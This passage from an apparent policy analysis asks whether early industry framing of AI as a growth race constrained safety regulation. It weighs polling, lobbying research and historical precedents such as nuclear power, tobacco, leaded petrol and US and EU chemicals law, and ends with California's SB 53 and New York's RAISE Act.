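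The email about a wrongful arrest did no worse than the one about China, even though by late 2021 growth had been the leading theme of federal AI documents for years and a federal commission had just endorsed the race frame. This result counts against the idea that early framing had made legislators unreceptive to other ways of seeing AI, and against the idea that they pay attention only to its economic side.

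Clicking on a story was an undemanding test, though, because it takes a legislator or an assistant a few seconds, while voting for a safety rule can lose a legislator donations and allies. A wrongful arrest has already harmed a named person, so a legislator who found that story interesting might still dismiss the risk that a future model will help somebody build a weapon. State legislators may also have been less exposed to the race frame than members of Congress, who deal with defence and foreign policy.

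### What voters say about safety and the race

Polls taken in 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict on whether Americans have accepted the race frame. In spring 2025 RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American government, asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. RAND concluded in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) that the public supports the government's aim of dominance in AI. A year later the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and staying ahead of China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) that most chose stricter rules.

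Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports for the news site Semafor on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens. Jones takes the result as a sign that voters and people in power see the AI race differently.

| Poll | Who paid for or published it | Subject of the question | Result |
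|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | RAND, from its own income and donations | Importance of US leadership in AI | 72% gave 6 or more out of 10; 37% gave 10 |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Change Research, the polling firm | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Jones, March 2026 | Human Artistry Campaign | Support for AI guardrails and copyright, and for leading China in technology | Guardrails and copyright more popular |

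The polls disagree mostly because they asked different questions. RAND asked about American leadership without a tradeoff, and nearly anyone will call a good thing important on those terms. Change Research asked people to give something up. Its own surveys contain both results. In March 2025, most voters supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress, and most also wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. In the 2026 survey, Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but more of them wanted it than opposed it, even though the question included the possibility of losing to China.

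Each poll has weaknesses. The Human Artistry Campaign wants copyright protection, so it was likely to publicise a poll that showed support for it. Change Research asked about "stricter rules" in general, so respondents could imagine rules they would like. They might answer differently if asked about an eight-week delay to a new medical product.

A better test makes people choose between specific alternatives without telling them which one the researchers care about. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such a test in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and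 whether the rules would be national or international.

Proposals that put safety first were chosen about 56 per cent of the time, and those favouring innovation about 44 per cent. This 12-point effect was about four times that of either of the other features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to be statistically significant. It varied with whether people saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally, but did not differ between left and right.

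Americans had heard the growth and race frames from their government and largest companies for most of a decade, yet they were still among the people who most clearly preferred safety. The race frame may have had some effect on whether people wanted national or international rules. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while Americans showed no clear preference and Chinese respondents wanted national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg connect the American and Chinese results with the two countries' position as the leading AI powers, and people in a leading country have reasons to distrust shared rules regardless of what their politicians say.

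Support for safety might have been even higher without the growth frame, and polls can't show what people would have thought if they had never encountered it. But the claim holds only if the frame was strong enough to stop rules that would otherwise have passed, and a public that still prefers safety can't be what stopped them.

Industry framing may have a more lasting effect on elites than on the general public. Lundgren and Tallberg compared ordinary respondents with an elite group of people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. Both groups preferred safety, but the elite group did so less strongly. Legislators and their advisers mostly come from this part of society, and they meet company representatives more often than other people do. However, elite respondents were also more inclined than others to put governments in charge instead of companies, which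 is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had simply absorbed the industry's view.

Voters' preferences may also have had little influence because few people chose a candidate based on them, at least before the 2026 elections. Legislators would then have been under little pressure to pass a popular rule, which would help explain why it failed even if the framing had persuaded nobody.

### How rarely lobbyists change a frame

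Policy debates are seldom reframed, even though individuals can change their minds within three weeks. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues on which organisations were lobbying the American federal government and found that only four were reframed over about four years. They did not choose the issues for their prominence, so the sample included many disputes that newspapers ignored. Policy did not change on most of the 98 issues either.

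This result supports the claim about AI in one respect, because a frame already in place is likely to stay there even when well-organised groups want to replace it. But it also weakens the claim, because it suggests that lobbyists can't impose a new frame whenever they choose. Their opponents answer them, and the officials they meet have usually dealt with the subject for years and know the arguments on both sides.

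AI companies may have had an easier task than most lobbyists, because there was little established debate about AI to overturn. Officials already saw new technology as a source of growth, so companies only had to maintain that frame. Judging by the low figure for reframing, maintaining a frame seems much easier than changing one.

People change their minds quickly but policy debates change slowly, which is a problem for the idea that persuasion makes frames last. If a frame lasted only because particular people remembered it, debates should drift as legislators retire, voters hear new arguments and staff change jobs. Yet the terms of debate stayed the same on almost all of the 98 issues. Persuasion can still explain a good deal over short periods, such as a vote that follows weeks of one-sided warnings about China, and it may explain why people close to government care somewhat less about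 safety than the public does. But for a frame to limit regulation for ten years, something has to keep it in use after the people who first accepted it have changed their minds or left. The most obvious candidate is the division of work within government, since officials whose job is to promote commerce will keep asking about growth, whoever they are.

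## How a frame decides which officials are in charge

Governments divide their work among departments and committees whose members judge a proposal mainly by their own concerns. When considering a pesticide, members of a farming committee will think first of harvests, and members of a health committee of residues in food. The early framing of a new technology can therefore affect how it is regulated by determining which department or committee takes charge of it.

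The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the best-known account of how framing determines which officials are in charge. They use "venue" for any body with authority to decide an issue, such as an agency, committee, court or state legislature. They use "image" for the way people usually understand the issue, which is much the same as a widely accepted frame.

### How insiders gain control and lose it

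Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on their work, describes a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. People become enthusiastic about a new technology, and the government supports it as the answer to some problem.
2. Officials with a duty to develop the technology take charge. The public loses interest because the main decision seems settled, and the officials work out the details with the industry.
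3. These insiders keep other people out by treating the remaining questions as dull or technical. Baumgartner and Jones call this arrangement a policy monopoly.
4. Critics who get nowhere with the insiders look for another venue, where people care about a different side of the issue. This is called venue shopping.
5. The new venue's involvement attracts journalists and more critics. The industry's image gets worse, and officials elsewhere have a reason to step in.

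The early steps could explain why the terms of a debate outlast the people in it, but the later steps are hard to reconcile with the view that an early frame limits regulation for good. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their 1993 book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) write that industries build favourable arrangements during periods of public enthusiasm and keep them for decades, but that the arrangements eventually end. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, they add that institutions are results of policy as well as causes of it, which is a reason not to treat the division of responsibilities as fixed.

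Baumgartner and Jones based the theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* on eight American issues, including nuclear power, pesticides, tobacco and car safety, using 50 to 80 years of press coverage, congressional records and data on regulation. But they chose the issues themselves and present the book as an account of how powerful economic interests can be defeated, so it is a poor guide to how often policy monopolies collapse.

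They later looked for the same pattern in American government budgets since the second world war. Most of the 3,300 or so annual changes in spending on particular programmes were very small, but 75 were increases of more than 160 per cent. A normal distribution would have produced only 15 to 20 extreme values. Long quiet periods with occasional jumps therefore seem to be common in American policy, although budget figures can't show that a new image or venue caused the jumps. The lobbying study's finding that only four of 98 issues were reframed also suggests that collapse is rare in any given period.

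### Nuclear power in the United States

Civilian nuclear power is the fullest example in their book. In 1955 Americans expected electricity from the atom to be "too cheap to meter", and supporters also promised jobs, cleaner air and less dependence on imported oil. Congress had already made two bodies it created in 1946 responsible for atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians, developed nuclear weapons, promoted commercial reactors and regulated their safety, but it gave most of its attention to the first two tasks. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose 18 members came from both houses of Congress, supervised the commission.

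The joint committee had exclusive authority over bills that mainly concerned atomic energy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee's members fully informed, and they could see secret data that other members of Congress could not. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the armed services committee for 18 years, but did not learn how many atomic weapons the country had until he joined the joint committee in 1971. The members were committed to nuclear power, and from late 1949 they often urged a more cautious commission to expand its programmes. Critics could appeal to no other committee in Congress except those that controlled spending.

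Critics outside Congress also struggled to be heard. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up*, an article about residents fighting a proposed plant, described a "self-serving network" of the commission, the joint committee, utilities, fuel suppliers and banks. It reported that scientists who challenged this network had trouble finding jobs.

From the late 1960s environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised concerns about safety, at first in public hearings on licences for new plants. By the 1970s negative press articles were beginning to outnumber positive ones. In March 1971 a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, reported the criticism in *U.S. Agency Under Fire* (1971). More congressional committees took an interest, and courts applied a 1969 environmental law to licences the commission had already granted. State and local governments used planning laws to delay construction,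 even though the federal government had claimed exclusive authority to regulate nuclear power (*Uranium Triangle*, 2022).

Safety groups argued that the commission had a conflict of interest because it regulated an industry it was also supposed to promote. In autumn 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law abolishing the commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over energy research. The joint committee ended in 1977, and Congress divided its responsibilities among committees less friendly to the industry. Utilities stopped ordering new plants at about the same time.

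The energy shortages of 1973 and 1974 are a plausible cause of the break-up. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant happened in 1979, too late to have caused it. According to a history quoted on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, supporters of other energy sources joined the commission's critics during the shortages, and Congress wanted an agency that would do research on energy in general. Some members of the joint committee also wanted to turn it into a committee on energy. Concern about energy supply, which is closer to the growth frame than to the safety frame, probably also helped to end the monopoly.

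The commission lasted 28 years, and the effects of its early choices outlasted it. Cairney reports that the costs of nuclear power took about 20 years to become clear, and by then the programme was too far advanced to reverse easily. Opponents of pesticides needed about ten years to break up a similar arrangement. Even if AI followed the shorter timeline, officials who took charge of it between 2016 and 2020 would only now be facing a serious challenge, although two cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

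### Tobacco companies look for a friendlier venue

Companies can go venue shopping too. In the United States, responsibility for cigarettes had gradually shifted from politicians concerned with farming to those concerned with health. When the EU revised its rules on tobacco products, tobacco companies tried to bring about the opposite shift.

The revision of the European tobacco products directive began in 2009 and covered packaging, ingredients and sales. The European Commission's health department drafted the proposal, and the European Parliament's committee on the environment and public health would normally lead on it. Philip Morris International mainly wanted to stop plain packaging, a ban on displaying cigarettes in shops and a ban on ingredients. Peeters, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive*, reconstructed its campaign from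 leaked company files, 581 documents obtained through freedom of information requests and four interviews. They call the campaign an attempt to "break the health silo", meaning to end health officials' control of the subject.

The company tried to involve people with other priorities at every stage. It prepared arguments to win over other parts of the Commission and recruited associations of tobacco growers and retailers to argue its case. In Parliament, it wanted the internal market committee to lead jointly with the health committee, so that arguments about trade would carry more weight. It employed more than 160 lobbyists, who had met 257 of the 754 members of Parliament by August 2012, before the proposal reached Parliament. Health campaigners in Brussels had the equivalent of five full-time staff working on the law.

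The plan to change the lead committee failed. In October 2012 the Commission's president forced the health commissioner, John Dalli, to resign over a cash-for-access affair involving a tobacco company, although Dalli denied wrongdoing. Members of Parliament became more suspicious of the industry, and one told Peeters and colleagues that giving the market committee a leading role would have been "another scandal".

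The company did better inside the Commission. In August 2012 the Commission's most senior civil servant and the head of its legal service asked the health department to delay the proposal, citing unresolved issues and doubts about its legal basis. Emails from early September suggest that the health department then removed plain packaging and the display ban from it. Senior officials outside the health department had at least 12 undisclosed contacts with the industry between 2010 and 2012. The proposal spent three years longer in the Commission than the previous directive, partly because officials had to prepare a much fuller impact assessment.

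These events don't prove that lobbying caused the deletions. The legal service may have had doubts of its own, and the leaked files came from only one company. But that company's files had described legal objections as the kind of argument that would appeal to these officials, and the two deleted measures were among those the company most wanted to stop.

The directive still became law in April 2014. It required health warnings on 65 per cent of the pack, down from the 75 per cent the Commission had proposed, and banned flavours such as menthol, though the menthol ban was delayed by four years. Only four national governments opposed it. The companies had weakened and delayed the law while the health department and the health committee remained formally in charge. Knowing which officials are formally responsible for AI may therefore reveal little about whose objections count.

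### How state AI bills found their supporters

When AI reached American state legislatures, it did not clearly belong to any one policy area. A bill on hiring software could be treated as a matter of jobs, civil rights or technology, and each choice would bring different people into the debate. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how legislators and campaigners made this choice between 2019 and 2022. They call it subsystem shopping, as distinct from venue shopping, which is choosing who will make the decision. A policy subsystem is the community of officials, interest groups and experts who regularly deal with a subject such as insurance.

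They found five cases in which states had enacted rules on the use of AI and examined four of them.

| State | What the law required | Subject it became attached to | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about software that assesses defendants before trial | Government use of technology, more than criminal justice | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | Notice and consent for AI analysis of job interviews, then reports on applicants' race | Employment | Both parties in 2019; some Republicans opposed in 2021 |
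| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers to test their own pricing systems and report the results | Insurance and consumer protection | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition in schools and policing | Education and policing together | Support from both parties, with Republicans divided |

Supporters of the Idaho bill first argued that the software might be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the Republican sponsor stressed transparency, and legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. A witness also won over some sceptics by describing a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The bill gained the support of the powerful bail insurance industry, which would lose business if courts used the software to release more people without bail.

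The two Colorado laws are the best comparison because the same state passed them a year apart. In 2021, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported the insurance bill, while 10 insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes. No academics testified. In 2022, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a developer with little experience of lobbying. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill, although it imposed stronger controls.

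Adding schools may have helped, since it made the 2022 bill about more than crime. But the insurance industry was much better organised than the makers of facial recognition software, so lobbying may explain as much of the difference as framing does.

Jacobson and colleagues argue that cooperation between the parties became harder after 2022, as AI became tied to subjects they already disagreed on and companies coordinated their lobbying. That may be right, but their four cases do not show a steady trend. The most partisan vote came in 2021, and the facial recognition law won support from both parties a year later. They also studied only bills that passed, so they could not tell whether partisanship had blocked others.

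Their survey, which followed the email experiment on state legislators described earlier, shows more clearly what divided the parties. Of 7,355 legislative offices, 129 replied. Asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be easy to address, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans chose major concern. But 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, and Republicans thought it much more important than Democrats did to listen to companies. Legislators interested in AI were probably overrepresented, given the low response rate. Still, the answers suggest that the parties agreed more about the risks than about how to address them, which is hard to explain by a growth frame that hid the risks from Republicans.

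### Commerce departments and the safety institutes

National governments mostly gave AI to officials responsible for technology and trade. In the United States, the standards agency that writes voluntary guidance on AI risks is part of the Commerce Department. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on AI, and the EU's AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this for a technology that people associate with growth. But these departments also had staff who understood computing, and no safety agency for AI existed when governments first needed one.

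The departments also restrict the industry they promote. The Commerce Department, for example, enforces the limits on selling advanced chips to China. In the European Parliament, the internal market and civil liberties committees jointly led on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The tobacco companies had wanted that kind of arrangement, in which market and non-market concerns have equal standing, but failed to get it. With AI, it gave people concerned about rights a leading role in a law that might otherwise have been about trade.

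American AI policy is also much less concentrated than nuclear policy was. No congressional committee has exclusive authority over AI, and critics who lose in Washington can go to 50 state legislatures. This mechanism should therefore constrain AI rules less than it constrained nuclear safety, unless Congress takes away the states' authority, as OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the federal government to do in 2025.

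The government institutes that test AI models help show how much a new frame changes in practice. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacobson and colleagues cite the American change as a sign of shifting policy, along with Vice President JD Vance's speech at a summit in Paris that February, in which he said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity."

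The new names show how ministers wanted people to see the institutes, but they are not evidence that the institutes could do less. Neither moved to another department. Neither had ever been able to compel a company to hand over a model or to block its release, so the renaming removed no such power. Both continued to study whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. This work is close to testing before release, one of the six safety measures, except that companies take part voluntarily.

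The institutes' tasks changed more than their powers. The British institute narrowed its focus, while the American one took on the job of resisting foreign rules that the government considers a burden on American companies. Its officials both test companies' models and defend those companies abroad. This is somewhat like the double role that critics objected to in the Atomic Energy Commission, although the institute's officials don't issue licenses.

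Staff and budgets are a better measure of change than names or stated tasks, because testing depends on a small number of specialists whom companies also want to hire. A government could cut specialists while keeping the word "safety" in an institute's name, or hire more after dropping it. Neither would require a new law, since ministers had set up both institutes by administrative decision. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, was created by statute, so its critics needed an act of Congress to remove it.

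## Who has to prove harm: leaded petrol and industrial chemicals

Officials who want to restrict a product usually need evidence of harm as well as authority, unless the law requires the company to show safety first. Nobody knows much about the long-term effects of a new technology, so the side with the burden of proof usually loses. Early industry framing could therefore have a lasting effect by influencing who bears that burden.

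### Leaded petrol

In 1922 researchers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which made faster cars possible. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. The surgeon general, who ran the service, asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger. Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. A director within the service advised against a government study, which might take a year, and suggested relying on industry data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

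General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the additive. By 1924 the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, a veto over what the bureau published. Bureau staff also used the trade name "ethyl" in their letters. One superintendent explained that the word "lead" would be "apt to prejudice somewhat against its use" if a letter reached the newspapers.

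In October 1924 five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after making tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol, and 35 others became seriously ill. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended sales, and the surgeon general called companies, unions and scientists to a conference in Washington.

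Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, told the conference that better motor fuel was "essential in our civilization" and called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Some health experts held similar views. Emery Hayhurst, who worked for Ohio's health department and consulted for Ethyl, agreed in a private letter that lead was undesirable. But he feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions, and wrote that industries must be free to proceed under supervision "if we are to survive among the nations". These are early versions of the growth frame and the race frame.

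Critics at the conference wanted the companies to prove that the additive was safe. Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, said instead that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard", but that nobody should discard so useful a product on the basis of opinion.

Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains why this offer suited Ethyl whether or not leaded petrol was harmful. Sales would continue if it was harmless, and if it was harmful they would continue for the many years needed to prove it. The promise to stop was also unenforceable.

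Most of the public health professionals agreed with Kehoe that a ban should wait for definite proof. The surgeon general appointed a committee of seven scientists, who studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. After seven months they reported that they saw "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol. They warned that slower harm might appear later and asked for publicly funded research to continue. The Public Health Service left that research to the industry, and Kehoe carried it out with Ethyl's money.

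It is hard to tell how much the industry's talk of progress mattered, because the critics already had the burden of proof. The surgeon general had opened the conference by saying that no federal law let the service act against such a substance, even if it proved harmful. The industry's frame gave officials a reason to leave the burden with the critics. Kehoe's rule lasted partly because his laboratory did most of the research. In 1966 he told a Senate hearing that most studies of lead in the general population had come from his laboratory, with funding from makers and sellers of lead additives.

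The geochemist Clair Patterson had challenged that research in 1965. Kehoe maintained that some lead in the body was normal. Patterson estimated that city air contained about 2,000 times as much lead as it had before industry, and that Americans' bodies contained at least 100 times the natural amount. The levels Kehoe had measured as normal were already the result of pollution.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 then changed what officials had to prove. It let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages. The manufacturers sued, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm, and at first they won. An article in the Congressional Record reported that Russell Train, then EPA's head, thought this ruling and another on asbestos in drinking water together imposed a "near-impossible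 burden".

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for EPA by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town without ever hitting it, and that EPA could therefore act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of injury.

Catalytic converters, as well as the legal standard, helped end the use of leaded petrol. Carmakers fitted them to new cars from 1975 to reduce other pollutants, but they need lead-free fuel, so a growing share of drivers had to stop buying leaded petrol. By 1995 it accounted for 0.6 per cent of sales, according to EPA (1996), and a ban on its use in road vehicles took effect in January 1996. By then, lead in American children's blood had fallen by 70 per cent. Nriagu estimates that the United States burned more than six million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and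 1985.

The burden of proof almost certainly delayed limits on lead, since EPA issued them three years after Congress changed the standard of proof. But Congress changed it only after Patterson's findings and a decade of growing public concern about pollution. That concern might have led to limits even if EPA had needed stronger proof of harm, though probably later.

### The 1976 law on industrial chemicals

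Congress had a chance to put the burden of proof on manufacturers when it wrote a general law on industrial chemicals, the *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976). The act covers chemicals other than pesticides, food additives, drugs and cosmetics, which have their own laws.

| Provision | What the 1976 act required | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chemicals | About 62,000 substances already in commerce could stay there without new safety data | EPA, one chemical at a time |
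| Orders to test | EPA had to find that data were lacking and tests necessary, and that the chemical might pose an "unreasonable risk" or that large-scale production was causing substantial exposure | EPA |
| New chemicals | Notice 90 days before manufacture, with whatever safety data the company already had | The company, but it had no general duty to test |
| Restrictions | EPA had to show an unreasonable risk, weighing the harm against the economic cost of a rule | EPA |
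| Choice of restriction | EPA had to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection | EPA |
| Challenges in court | EPA had to support its rule with "substantial evidence" | EPA |

The provision for existing chemicals was an existing-product exemption. EPA could restrict these chemicals only with data that companies had no duty to produce. It could order a company to test, but usually only after finding some sign of risk. The review *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy* calls this a "logical paralysis". This slightly overstates the problem, because EPA could also order tests when people had substantial exposure to a chemical made in large quantities. But it still had to make a formal rule each time, and EPA officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that this took between two and ten years.

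The act also gave companies a reason not to test voluntarily. By the mid-1970s they could spend $1,000 to $2,000 on an Ames test, which shows whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) explains that a positive result could be enough for EPA to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk and order much more expensive tests, whereas a company that had never run the test had nothing to report. In 1983 an official at a congressional research office told senators that only 17 per cent of notices for new chemicals included mutation data, and that cost was probably not the reason.

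### What the chemical industry asked for and received

Staff at the White House's Council on Environmental Quality wrote the first draft of the law in 1970. It would have required companies to show that a new chemical met EPA's test standards before they sold it. Lawyers in the Commerce Department, where a council of chief executives advised the government on pollution, removed that requirement before President Nixon sent the bill to Congress in 1971.

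When a senator tried to restore mandatory clearance of new chemicals, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, the industry's trade group, said that such rules would "impede innovation". Its witness told the Senate that animal tests could delay a product by three or four years and cost $200,000, and that excessive testing requirements would stop smaller companies from innovating. The association supported the administration's version, which left testing of existing chemicals largely voluntary. Russell Train, then chairman of the government council that had drafted the original bill, also opposed mandatory clearance, but because of the workload it would create for EPA.

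In 1972 the Senate passed a bill that required test results for all new chemicals, with some exemptions. The House passed a weaker bill, and the two chambers could not agree in that Congress or the next. *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, a 1977 legislative history, reports that House negotiators faced heavy pressure from industry lobbyists.

In 1975 a scandal over workers poisoned by the pesticide Kepone at a Virginia factory revived demands for a law. The House committee then adopted what the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Anticipation* (1976) described as an "industry-supported" substitute. It differed from an earlier House draft in several ways:

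- a chemical had to contribute "significantly" to an unreasonable risk before EPA could act;
- EPA had to consider the cost of tests before ordering them;
- a Commerce Department representative joined the committee that recommended chemicals for testing;
- EPA needed a court order to keep a new chemical off the market while it wrote a rule;
- small businesses were free of most duties to report and keep records.

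Negotiators from the two chambers softened some of these changes, and the act passed by 73 votes to 6 in the Senate and 360 to 35 in the House. Dow Chemical had argued that 27 existing laws made a new one unnecessary, but the act required companies to notify EPA about every new chemical that was not exempt. Industry representatives later said that they had accepted the requirement in exchange for fewer reporting duties. James O'Reilly, an industry lawyer who helped write the provisions, has since called the act a "failed statute".

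This history fits the idea that an early frame can persist in a law. The Commerce Department and the chemical companies treated delay to new products as the main danger, and the act made EPA weigh that delay before it could require much. But lobbying explains the same concessions even if framing had no effect. According to the 1977 history, legislators were also tired after five years of debate and wanted to show results before an election. A stricter bill had a majority in the Senate but never in the House, so it might have failed even if companies had never mentioned innovation.

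### Thirty years of results

By 2006, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2006), EPA had used the act to require tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals and had banned or limited only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. In 1998 it began asking companies to volunteer data on about 2,800 chemicals made in large quantities, but for more than 200 of these, no company would agree to provide it.

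EPA did more about new chemicals, even though it usually had to estimate their toxicity from similar substances. By 2006 its reviews had led to some action on more than 3,600 of them. An action could be much milder than a ban, so the comparison with the five existing chemicals is not exact. But EPA found it far easier to ask for changes before factories, customers and workers depended on a chemical.

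Asbestos tested EPA's power to restrict existing chemicals. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA ordered a phase-out of most products containing it. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule. The judges did not dispute that asbestos causes cancer, but they found that EPA had compared a ban mainly with doing nothing, when the act required it to consider milder measures first and show that each would leave too much risk. They also objected to the cost, which for some products was $200–300 million to save about seven lives.

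EPA did not appeal. Officials told GAO the legal standard was so high that it had generally discouraged them from trying to ban or restrict other chemicals. American use of asbestos still fell sharply, in large part because injured workers sued its makers. Liability for harm, another of the six safety measures, therefore achieved part of what EPA could not.

The United States regulated medicines differently from industrial chemicals. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Creager cites research in which about 7 per cent of marketed drugs tested positive for causing mutations, compared with 20 per cent of commercial chemicals. The researchers attributed the difference to early screening by drug companies. But companies would presumably have been more careful with drugs under any law, because people swallow them on purpose, so the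 figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the burden of proof.

The drug law also fits poorly with the framing argument. American legislators valued new medicines and the companies that made them, yet after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people in 1937, they still required evidence in advance. A disaster with an obvious cause can apparently overcome concern about innovation, but cancers that appear decades after exposure to one of many chemicals seldom have the same effect.

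### The 2016 reform

Congress left the main parts of the act unchanged for 40 years. By the 2000s chemical companies also wanted reform, because the weak law had done little to make the public trust their products. In 2016 members of both parties passed the Lautenberg Act, which changed the burden of proof in several places:

- EPA may order tests to help it decide which chemicals to examine, without first finding that they might be dangerous.
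- EPA must evaluate existing chemicals on a timetable.
- It must ignore costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, though it still considers them when it chooses a restriction.
- The "least burdensome" requirement has gone.
- A company cannot make a new chemical until EPA has formally determined its risk, as GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) explains.

Existing chemicals stay on sale while EPA evaluates them, and companies still have no general duty to test a new chemical before they submit it, so EPA needs staff and money to make the law work. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* reported in 2023 that the agency had missed most of its deadlines. But the new standard allowed EPA to return to asbestos, and in March 2024, 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos, the agency banned chrysotile, the only form that American companies still imported.

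The industry now complains mostly about slow reviews of new chemicals. EPA's authority to charge companies for its reviews was due to expire at the end of September 2026, which gave Congress a reason to reopen the law. In January 2026 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a draft bill that would make it easier for new chemicals to reach the market, and presented it as a way to strengthen supply chains and American manufacturing. In September 2025 EPA had proposed judging each use of a chemical separately, replacing a 2024 rule under which it reached one conclusion about the whole chemical. That change could let a dangerous chemical avoid an overall finding of unreasonable risk because some of its uses are safe.

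### Europe's REACH regulation

The European Union put more of the burden of proof on companies in a 2006 regulation called REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). Under its rule of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with information about its hazards, and larger quantities require more information. Companies had to register existing chemicals in stages, starting with the most heavily used in 2010 and ending in 2018. By then they had registered more than 21,000 substances.

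Under REACH, European authorities still have to show an unacceptable risk to justify most restrictions. The burden shifts further to companies for the most dangerous substances on an official list, which they may use only with specific permission. Companies sometimes submit poor data, and German government scientists found many gaps when they checked registrations for high-volume chemicals. Still, European officials usually begin with some information about a chemical, whereas their American counterparts often had to prove that they needed that information.

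Like the US, the EU exempted existing chemicals from testing for a quarter of a century. Its law required tests for chemicals that came onto the market after September 1981 but not for about 100,000 older ones. By the 1990s European governments had the same problem as EPA, with little information about thousands of widely used substances. This history counts against the simplest framing explanation, that Americans saw chemicals as a source of growth and Europeans saw them as a source of danger.

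Supporters of REACH used the growth frame against this exemption. In a 2001 policy paper, the European Commission argued that testing only new chemicals discouraged companies from inventing replacements for old ones. REACH lists competitiveness and innovation among its aims, alongside health and the environment. An argument about innovation therefore helped to protect existing chemicals in the United States and to end their protection in Europe. The growth frame can support either placement of the burden of proof, depending on whether people compare new products with a world without rules or with the older products they would replace.

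Other differences probably mattered more. Sweden, Austria and Finland, which had strict chemicals laws, joined the EU in 1995. Green parties held office in several European countries when officials were planning the reform, and food scandals had damaged trust in official assurances. European chemical companies lobbied hard against REACH and, like the American industry in 1976, won concessions, including lighter requirements for substances made in small quantities. They failed to keep the exemption for existing chemicals.

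### Releasing an AI model before showing that it is safe

No general federal law in the United States requires a company to show that an AI model is safe before releasing it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new model. The state can fine a company that breaks its own published plan. It cannot block a release for lack of proof that the model is safe, and the law sets no minimum tests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

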